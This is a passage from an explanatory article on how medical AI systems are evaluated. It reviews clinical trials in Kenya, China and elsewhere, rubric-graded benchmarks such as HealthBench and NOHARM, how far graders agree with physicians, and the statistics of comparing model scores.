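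A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient separately and provided the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

The health workers said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

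The test results are harder to dispute. The table shows how many patients each plan would have tested. Patients without symptoms count as not having the condition.

| Patients | Original plan | Revised plan | Physician's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with malaria | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| 560 without malaria | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| 15 with a urinary tract infection | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 339 without one | 25 | 38 | 11 |
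| 49 with anaemia | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 without anaemia | 37 | 60 | 16 |

Better use of tests would mean more tests for patients with a condition and fewer for the rest. Across the three conditions, the revised plans would have tested 20 of the 79 cases instead of 19, and 376 patients without the condition instead of 362. The model's advice reduced unnecessary malaria tests, but it increased unnecessary tests for the other two conditions by more. For one patient with malaria, the model advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test from the original plan and kept the malaria drug.

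Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to sort the model's advice. The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

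A proxy outcome fails when a change improves what researchers measure without improving the result that the measure is supposed to stand for. Here, the proxy was the health workers' opinion of the tool, and the result was whether tests went to the patients who needed them. Even a usually informative proxy may fail in this way. Health workers might be good judges of their own plans but still overrate changes suggested in confident, fluent prose.

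Expert ratings may have the same problem. Three academic physicians reviewed the notes of 59 patients, chosen mainly because the clinic's physicians had seen serious problems in the original plan or a large change in the revised one. The reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of less than four points, which could be due to chance.

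It isn't clear which group was right. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the model's instructions had called a low priority. The reviewers may have known more about its long-term risks, while the clinic's physicians may have doubted that treating it would help with the problem that brought the patient in. The two groups may therefore have disagreed about which outcome mattered, and a more careful rating scale wouldn't resolve that. The use of tests is also only a proxy for patients' health, which the study didn't track.

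### Trials in which models helped

Models have improved people's answers on prepared cases. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who could use a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none in the control group. The students lacked knowledge that the model had, and they didn't have to collect the facts from a patient.

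A model can improve physicians' decisions in most cases and worsen them in others, and a single accuracy figure would show only the net effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

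Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, report benefits for real patients. Their trial included 2,069 people at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model, asked patients about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations then averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used PreA. Patients who used it also rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

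The specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports. This comparison is weak because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The time saved is better evidence, and it matters in a crowded hospital.

Tao and colleagues also checked whether PreA had changed the specialists' decisions. They used a program to predict from the specialists' notes which patients had used PreA, and its predictions were about as accurate as guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that the specialists were not copying PreA's suggestions. But the same result means that the trial found no improvement in decisions, although 65% of the specialists said PreA was useful for making them.

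The trial that came closest to measuring patients' health took place in 16 private clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of the country's primary care. Half had a tool based on GPT-4o that read the patient's record as the officer filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Researchers phoned the 9,691 enrolled patients after three and 14 days. They counted treatment as having failed if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis.

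Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the largest clinic, for instance, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

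Family physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. These ratings may not reflect better decisions, because the physicians were judging the notes, and officers could copy the tool's text into them. The trial found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost 4 cents.

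Notes improved without a clear benefit to patients, but the trial was too small to establish whether note quality is another failed proxy for patient outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 23% reduction in the odds of failure would take at least 40,000 patients under the same assumptions. Their results rule out a large benefit but are compatible with a modest one, of up to 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

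Officers in Kenya also often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, found that 99% of the tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines. A benchmark that scored this agreement would have rated the tool as nearly perfect, but the review also found a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of the 1,469 records. Of these 115 recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes.

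### Newer models and better interfaces

One objection to the Oxford trial is that current models are better. Adam Mahdi, its senior author, told Science News that the models' medical knowledge was already so good that it would be hard to improve, and that the problem was their interaction with people. That is fair for naming conditions, but the models scored 56% on level of care, which left plenty of room for improvement. A newer model might also ask better questions, which could recover some of the points lost to patients' wording and longer conversations.

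Asking questions is a large part of a doctor's work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone in 66 of 80 cases. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented patients whose first messages were short and vague. One patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping insulin. Together with the other symptoms, this suggests a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

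In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply recommended self-care before the patient had answered any question. The researchers then repeated the conversations with a general instruction to ask the most important questions first, correct dangerous plans and write a summary for a clinician. In the repeated conversations, none of the 12 first replies recommended self-care, and 10 conversations included a summary, up from none.

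This suggests that developers can fix part of the problem with little effort. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The study was very small, with one run per conversation and scripted patients who were never tired, frightened or inclined to stop reading. It showed that the models' behaviour changed but did not test whether anyone would make a better decision.

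Training users may also help. In Li, Li and colleagues' *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (2026), 2,113 people from 11 Chinese provinces used the same chatbot, and half first had access to videos of up to 30 seconds on how to use it. Raters judged from the conversations how well people understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without. People aged 40 and over gained about twice as much as younger people. But this outcome is again a proxy, and because every participant had the chatbot, the trial can't show whether using it was better than not using it.

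The Oxford results are therefore a poor estimate of how people would do with today's models, but they are still good evidence that people can make poor decisions even when using a model with a high benchmark score. A developer who believes a new model or interface has solved this problem could repeat the test.

### Whether trials take too long

By the time the Oxford trial appeared, its models were more than a year old. Agweyu and colleagues say their own results should be treated as a benchmark for one point in time, because newer models are likely to be better. If every model needed a trial like theirs, developers would always have replaced the model before the evidence was available.

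Earlier publication would remove much of the delay, though, because the trials themselves were not especially slow. The Kenyan team enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in 12 weeks, but the paper came out 11 months after enrolment ended. Abaluck and colleagues needed four months for their 660 visits. They compared two plans for the same patient, which required far fewer patients than comparing separate groups, and a urine test cost about 50 cents.

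Study size is a harder problem. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can easily trace to the model and those that matter most, such as deaths, which have many other causes. Deaths and hospital admissions are so rare in primary care that the Kenyan researchers estimated they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on these outcomes, and no developer will run a study that large for every model update.

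Some trial findings should still apply to newer models because they depend partly on the people and the setting, such as how often clinical officers ignore a red alert or which symptoms people forget to mention. Raman and colleagues propose a public database of trials and the assumptions each one tested, so that a team with a new model could look up what is already known about its users. Hua and colleagues' experiment suggests that such findings would still need checking when the interface changes, but a small study of users' decisions may be enough.

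## Whether newer and more realistic benchmarks close the gaps

Few developers can run a trial for every new model, so several teams have built benchmarks that look more like clinical work. OpenAI's HealthBench tests replies to people's health questions, and HealthBench Professional tests replies to clinicians. MedHELM, from Stanford, covers many kinds of hospital task. NOHARM scores the potential harm in a model's advice about real consultations, and Medmarks combines 30 openly available benchmarks. All five require models to write at least some answers in free text, so each needs a way to grade them.

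### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation in HealthBench. A rubric is a list of criteria. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending a person to hospital when necessary, and can carry positive or negative points.

Suppose the woman with Graves' disease tells a chatbot that she can't sleep, her heart races and she has lost weight. Here is an invented rubric with three possible replies:

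| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an overactive thyroid as a possible cause | +7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor for blood tests this week | +8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains which symptoms need emergency care | +6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests trying a relative's thyroid tablets | −8 | No | No | Yes |
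| Points | 25 possible | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Score | | 76% | 72% | 68% |

A second language model, the grader, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. A program then works out the score:

score = points for all the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

The HealthBench score is the average score across all conversations. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 graded the responses.

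A HealthBench score therefore measures how much of what physicians wanted in a reply the model provided. A score of 70% doesn't mean that the model was right 70% of the time, because the criteria cover completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions as well as accuracy. The total is useful, but it doesn't measure medical knowledge or safety. The three replies have similar scores, even though B misses the likely diagnosis and C gives dangerous advice.

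The total also depends on how many points each criterion is worth. If emergency advice were worth 12 points instead of 6, B would score 77% and A only 61%. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people set HealthBench's points by hand, without a transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another or a formal link to medical evidence. It proposes generating rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines instead. That would make the medical criteria easier to defend, but guidelines are probably less help in deciding how many points to give for plain language.

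### How far graders agree with physicians

To compare HealthBench's automated grader with people, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 common criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 judgements. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion that at least two of them had judged.

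Physicians judged that replies met the criteria 77% of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of pairs, so the physicians' actual agreement of 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. On OpenAI's measure, both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1 is therefore a fair substitute for a second physician, although physicians' grading is itself not very reliable.

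Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and 81.8% remained unexplained after allowing for the physician and the criterion. Disagreement was highest on whether a reply should have asked for more context (30.0%) and on emergency referrals (25.8%). The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling in the missing information. This would make grading more consistent, but real users leave things out, so the conversations would become more like exam vignettes.

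Averaging over 5,000 conversations removes most random disagreements between physicians and the grader, but not a preference they share, such as one for long and cautious replies. Averaging has the same limit with automatic metrics for summaries.

Narrower questions seem to produce better agreement. NOHARM's grader, which mainly checks whether a plan includes a particular action, such as ordering a urine test, agreed with physicians at a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that agreement with six experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79 when a tree of yes-or-no questions replaced broader principles. By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites Nasser's finding that language models giving overall marks hardly agreed at all (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04).

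### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench has 5,000 simulated conversations, and 262 physicians with links to 60 countries helped create it. Some of the conversations have several turns, but the model writes only the reply to the last message, so it can ask a question but never has to use the answer. Few of the conversations are about older people or managing a long-term illness.

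Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, compare this set-up to an advice line that works without human oversight. They think HealthBench is a valuable stress test for such a service, but that its rubrics favour exhaustive, risk-averse replies. A clinician who wants quick help with a prescription may prefer a shorter one. OpenAI's team accepts that physicians disagree about what makes a good reply and, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, calls disagreement "inherent in the exercise".

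In March 2026, Wizwand's *LLM Evaluation on HealthBench (test)* (2026) listed GPT-5 at 62.6%, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 53.0%, Gemini 3 Flash at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.5%. Developers have since replaced these models. The same page also gives scores under a different set of criteria, Qworld, and there Qwen3-30B rises from sixth place to second. EMARKETER cautions that OpenAI, whose models do well on HealthBench, created the benchmark. An OpenAI model also grades the answers.

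*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer population because it covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work. It divides them into advice about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians worked on each rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 525 cases and adjusts scores for length, which partly addresses the complaint about exhaustive answers.

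The team chose cases that were high quality, representative and difficult for OpenAI's best models at the time. Choosing difficult cases leaves room for later models to improve, but it makes the set less representative, so a score of 50% doesn't estimate how well a model handles clinicians' ordinary requests. It may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors' models that struggle with different cases.

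In May 2026, Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026) listed a system called MDIA at 62.7 and ChatGPT for Clinicians at 59. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. Physicians' answers scored lower than all of these. Models may give better answers in writing than a busy physician does. The scoring may also disadvantage physicians, because the physicians who wrote the rubrics had time to think of everything a reply could include, while a physician answering a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows.

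### Potential harm in real consultations

NOHARM comes closer to measuring the result that matters in care. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists about their patients. Physicians read a random selection and picked cases with enough detail and clinical importance. The benchmark has 100 of these cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and ten variants of each case that change details that shouldn't affect the advice.

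The team altered details of the original cases to protect patients' identities, and in 61% of cases specialists supplied missing facts or made small changes to the recommendations.

Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 distinct options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). A score counts as severe only if all three physicians agree.

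In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

A grader made of language models picks out the actions in a model's plan and matches them to the options. The main score combines recall (how many of the appropriate actions the plan includes) with precision (how many of its matched actions are appropriate). Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so the 24 isn't an estimate of how much worse severe harm is than mild harm.

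They tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, mostly in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, the plans contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. The weakest system therefore avoided only about a third of the severe errors that doing nothing would have caused, while the best avoided more than nine-tenths.

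More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. MedQA can't detect this kind of failure, because the right action is always among the options. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors, with no significant difference between them. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, July 2026) nevertheless announced a win for the company's own tool.

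Wu and colleagues say their harm rates are indicators based on a rubric and don't estimate how often patients would be harmed. The grader is strict and often counts an action as missing when the plan only implies it. The raters came mainly from academic hospitals, and the cases may not represent hospital inpatients or simple visits. Precision also includes only actions that match an option on the list, so a dangerous suggestion that none of the eight models or the physicians had produced wouldn't lower the score.

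### Covering more of medicine: MedHELM and Medmarks

Bedi and colleagues aimed for content validity by defining the range of work before choosing the tests. They drew up a list of tasks, and 29 clinicians reviewed it and suggested additions. The final list has 121 tasks in five categories: clinical decisions, clinical notes, communication with patients, medical research, and administration. The team then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover these tasks. Seventeen already existed, five were adapted from existing datasets, and 13 were new. Twelve of the new ones use health records.

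Coverage is thin, with only one benchmark in 15 of the 22 task groups. The average also gives every benchmark the same weight, regardless of how often clinicians do the work it represents. For a hospital that mainly wants help with billing codes, the score on the billing-code benchmark is more useful than the average.

For the 13 benchmarks with free-text answers, a jury of three language models rates accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. Bedi and colleagues report that the jury agreed with clinicians better than clinicians agreed with one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.47 against 0.43. The evidence is weak, because it comes from 56 answers on two benchmarks and the 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The team also compared the jury with the average of several clinicians' ratings, but compared clinicians with one another in pairs. This favors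 the jury because an average is less noisy than one person's rating.

On one of the two benchmarks, a note-writing task, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.31, compared with 0.45 for ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that they need clinicians' ratings on more benchmarks, and that a rubric for each item might work better than one for each benchmark.

The published scores are from May 2025, when DeepSeek R1 ranked first, winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with eight other models. All nine are now out of date. They scored 0.74 to 0.85 on clinical notes and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. Part of this difference could come from generous marking rather than better performance on notes, because a jury marks most free text out of five, while a billing code has to match the correct one.

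Fourteen of MedHELM's datasets are private, which protects patients and keeps the items out of training data. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) object that outsiders can't replicate such results. Every benchmark in their own collection is open, so anyone can rerun it, but developers can also train on it. In NOHARM, 30% of the cases are public and 70% are private. When Wu and colleagues gave two models the answers to the public cases, the models did almost perfectly on those and much worse on the private ones, so this kind of cheating would be easy to spot.

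Medmarks combines 30 benchmarks but adds no new population. The benchmarks include MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and HealthBench, along with tests of medical calculation, error correction in notes and simulated consultations. A program can check the answers in 19 of them, and language models grade the rest, usually in pairs.

In May 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first of 61 models on Medmarks' checkable benchmarks, with a win rate of 66%. It came eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, where GPT-5.2 led with 64%. A win rate depends on which models are compared and doesn't measure how often the winner is right. Warner and colleagues say that Medmarks still mostly tests answering single questions, covers little about safety or fairness, and doesn't establish clinical competence.

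### The gap between knowledge tests and practice tests

Gong and colleagues used results from 39 benchmarks to argue that models are better at recalling medical knowledge than at applying it in practice. They classified 21 benchmarks as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. The practice scores include 45.8% on DiagnosisArena, which uses difficult cases from medical journals, 60% on HealthBench and 69.7% on MedAgentBench, which has tasks in a simulated record system. The review gives a range of 40% to 50% for safety.

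These ranges can't measure a gap between knowing and doing, because the models and scoring methods differ along with the type of test. One figure is the share of right answers, another the share of rubric points, and another the share of completed tasks. Gong and colleagues reported the scores as published, without pooling or converting them.

The classification is also doubtful, because the practice group includes Medbullets and a Swedish licensing exam, which both consist of exam questions. The review also gives maximum scores of 0.91 for safety and 0.86 for effectiveness on CSEDB, another practice test, but neither score falls within the review's stated ranges.

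Difficulty may explain much of the difference. Medmarks includes both MedQA and MedXpertQA, a newer set of exam questions. Gong and colleagues classify both as knowledge tests. Models in Medmarks averaged 78% on MedQA and 24% on MedXpertQA. That 54-point gap has nothing to do with clinical practice, and it is larger than the gap between the review's two groups.

A fairer comparison keeps the cases and the models the same. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% when models had to get the information through conversation. This drop of about 19 points is better evidence of a real weakness, at least in the models of that time, and is smaller than many of the differences in the review.

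### Grading what an agent does on the way

An agent working in a record system takes many steps before it reaches an answer. Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks should assess an agent's clinical reasoning, the safety of its process and its use of resources, as well as its final output. Suppose two agents correctly diagnose appendicitis. One orders a blood test and an ultrasound, while the other also orders a CT scan, an MRI scan and a dozen unnecessary tests. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would rate them equally, even though the second agent exposed the patient to radiation and delayed other patients' scans.

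Newer benchmarks close these gaps unevenly. PhysicianBench checks 670 points across its 100 tasks. A program inspects changes to the medical record, and rubrics are used to grade reasoning and documentation. NOHARM's raters judged only medical harm to the patient, not cost, so a model may lose little or no credit for recommending a harmless but wasteful test.

Scores on multi-step tasks also mean something different from scores on single questions. If a task has seven steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete about 70% of tasks without a mistake, assuming the errors are independent. An agent that scores 70% on such tasks can therefore be more reliable per step than a model that scores 90% on single questions. Process grading needs validation too, because two good doctors may investigate the same patient in a different order, and a fixed list of steps would penalise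 one of them.

### Questions written afresh

MedEvalArena is designed to avoid contamination by having language models write a new exam whenever researchers need one. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa, Alaa and colleagues (2026) had six models write multiple-choice questions on topics that matched the mix of specialties among US physicians. The same six models checked the questions, and at least four had to accept each one, until every model had contributed 50. The team found no copies or near-copies of questions from MedQA and other public sources.

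All six models then took the 300-question exam. Their scores ranged from 85.7% for Kimi K2 to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The models date from late 2025 and are no longer current. Good scores on new questions are evidence that the models' exam results don't come only from memorised items.

Five physicians answered 90 of the questions and got 85.6% right. The six models together scored 94.4%, but a question counted as correct if at least three of them answered it correctly. The difference could also be due to chance. The physicians flagged 17 questions as possibly wrong or illogical, but another physician, with access to the AI tool OpenEvidence, upheld the original answers for all of them.

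This method has two weaknesses. It still produces exam questions about invented patients, and it lets models decide which questions are good enough to test models. Four of the six judges were more likely to give a question the top mark for medical accuracy if they had answered it correctly themselves, by 17 to 33 percentage points. On the 79 questions to which all six judges gave the top mark, average accuracy was 98.3%. A sound question that most models misunderstand might never get into the exam, so the method could hide the failures researchers want to find.

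### Better tests that still need validating

The new benchmarks answer some of the four questions much better than MedQA does.

| Benchmark | Population | Clinical task | Construct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Partly: many countries, but simulated users | Better: writing a reply | Open: one total mixes several qualities | Open: physicians' criteria |
| HealthBench Professional | Better: clinicians using ChatGPT, with difficult cases favoured | Better: three named uses | Open: also a mixed total | Open: physicians' criteria |
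| MedHELM | Partly: some real records, no single population | Much better: 121 named tasks | Partly: separate scores by category | Open: varies by benchmark |
| NOHARM | Better: specialist consultations at one health system | Better: advising a primary care doctor | Better: safe and complete plans | Closer: potential harm, as judged by experts |
| Medmarks | Open: a mixture of existing datasets | Partly: many tasks, mostly single questions | Open: overall win rate | Open: varies by benchmark |
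| MedEvalArena | Open: balanced by doctors' specialties, not by patients | No better: choosing an answer | Open: said to be medical reasoning | No better: matching a key |

Newer benchmarks have made real progress on tasks. A model that has to write a management plan can leave something out, and most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions of this kind, which multiple-choice scores could not have revealed. NOHARM also reports separate rates for severe errors, which addresses Sun and colleagues' complaint that a single accuracy figure hides dangerous mistakes.

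However, simulated conversations and expert rubrics are also constructed tests, so Alaa and colleagues' objection to simulated patients applies to them too. Most checks so far have measured whether the grader agrees with physicians. In Kane's terms, such agreement supports the scoring but not the extrapolation to real patients, because the grader and physicians could agree perfectly on criteria that don't affect patients' health. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of AI with physicians use simulated vignettes and structured cases, and don't establish safety in real care.

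NOHARM is the strongest candidate for an exception, because its cases were based on real patients and its experts rated harm directly. But those experts predicted what would happen if a doctor followed the plan exactly, and no one observed the result. In the same project, 101 physicians wrote better plans with a model's help but often left out its good suggestions, and the researchers scored those plans with the same rubrics. Expert predictions can also be wrong or disputed. In the Nigerian study, two groups of physicians disagreed about whether a model had improved the care plans.

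## What the gaps do to comparisons between models

Most people look up benchmark scores to find out which of two models is better. The answer can depend on details the benchmark doesn't define, such as how many of its questions should be about long-term illness.

### How the mix of questions can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A answers 60% of questions about chronic illness correctly and 90% of all other questions, while model B gets 80% and 86%. If w is the share of questions about chronic illness, their total scores are

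A = 60w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 30w

B = 80w + 86(1 − w) = 86 − 6w

These accuracies are made up, but the shares of 5.5% for consumer benchmarks and 39% for US office visits come from Rajkomar and colleagues' study.

| Share of questions about chronic illness | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, as in the six benchmarks | 88.4% | 85.7% | A by 2.7 points |
| 14.5%, if every medication question counts too | 85.7% | 85.1% | A by 0.5 |
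| 16.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% | Tie |
| 39%, as in office visits | 78.3% | 83.7% | B by 5.4 |

The scores are equal when 90 − 30w = 86 − 6w, which gives w = 4/24, or one sixth. B overtakes A above that share. A family practice that chose A for its benchmark score would get the worse model for its own patients.

A reversal like this can happen only if each model is better at one kind of question, since a model that is ahead on both kinds stays ahead in any mix. Publishing the two accuracies separately would solve the problem, because a clinic could then put its own share of each kind into the formula, which it can't do with a single total.

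In one real comparison, a different mix of questions could have reversed the ranking of two models. On the first German medical exam, Cirkel and colleagues measured 96.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.7% for Kimi K2.5, both from early 2026. Claude did better on questions without images (99.3% against 98.8%) and Kimi on questions with them (84.0% against 82.5%). About 14% of the questions had images. If more than a quarter had, Kimi would have come first with the same accuracies. However, Kimi answered only eight more of the 520 image questions correctly, which could easily be luck.

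### What an average hides

When an average weights billing codes and emergency advice equally, a five-point gain on billing offsets a five-point loss on emergency advice, a trade few hospitals would accept.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, looked at what an average conceals within exam questions alone. They gave 71 models 1,100 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA, with 100 on each of 11 topics. They then estimated each model's ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer is

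P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability on the topic, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model gets more credit for questions that separate models well.

GPT-5 came first overall and led on eight of the 11 topics. Kimi K2 came 12th overall but beat GPT-5 on communication by 2.04 to 1.05, a gap of about one standard deviation. On the lungs and kidneys, Kimi K2 scored 0.58. Newer models have replaced both, but a clinic choosing from the overall ranking would not have seen these differences between topics.

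The communication result is uncertain because it rests on only 31 questions. Luo and colleagues dropped the other 69 after checking whether the answers within each topic seemed to reflect a single ability. Across all topics, only 645 of the 1,100 questions passed. The check may have rejected some good questions, because 71 models are few for a test of this kind. But a cardiology score may well combine anatomy, reading heart tracings and choosing drugs, which would make it another average over unlike tasks.

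### When nearly every answer is right

A benchmark reaches its ceiling when most models answer most items correctly, so that the scores no longer separate them. In the Spanish specialty exams, all 12 model configurations answered the same 668 of 828 questions correctly and missed the same ten. Any differences between their scores came from the remaining 150 questions.

Six of the configurations that García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort with two prompts. All six got between 787 and 795 of 839 questions right (about 94% to 95%). On the nursing exam, with the neutral prompt, the lowest effort beat the highest by one question. The scores still distinguished GPT-5.2 from weaker models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 got about 85%.

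Comparing models only on hard questions makes the differences between them look larger without adding much evidence. On the second German exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.7 percentage points on all 3,244 text questions and by 6.2 points on the 323 that Cirkel and colleagues listed as hard for models. But each model's number of mistakes barely changed, from about 37 on the full set to 35 on the hard set for Gemini, and from about 60 to 55 for Claude. Separating the models more reliably would take new hard questions.

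### How much of a lead is luck

Even a benchmark with a well-defined population contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The best Spanish score is 94.8% on 839 questions, so its standard error is about 0.77 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.5 points either way. The same model could plausibly have scored 93.5% or 96% on another set of similar questions.

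This margin accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. It doesn't include how much the answers would vary on a second run, and it can't correct for having the wrong population.

The formula gives too small a margin of error when questions come in groups, such as several about the same patient. A model that misunderstands the patient may get all of them wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. The Fitbit questions in Rajkomar and colleagues' collection are grouped this way.

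A reader who has only the total scores of two models must combine both margins of error to compare them. Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 880. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so A's lead could be luck.

A paired test can give a smaller margin of error if both models answered the same questions, because it uses only the questions on which they disagreed. If A alone was right on 30 questions and B alone on 10, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If A alone was right on 110 and B alone on 90, the margin is about 2.8 points. The totals are 900 and 880 in both cases, so readers need the question-by-question results to tell the cases apart.

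Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing two models question by question usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this pairing for comparisons in general because it requires no extra questions.

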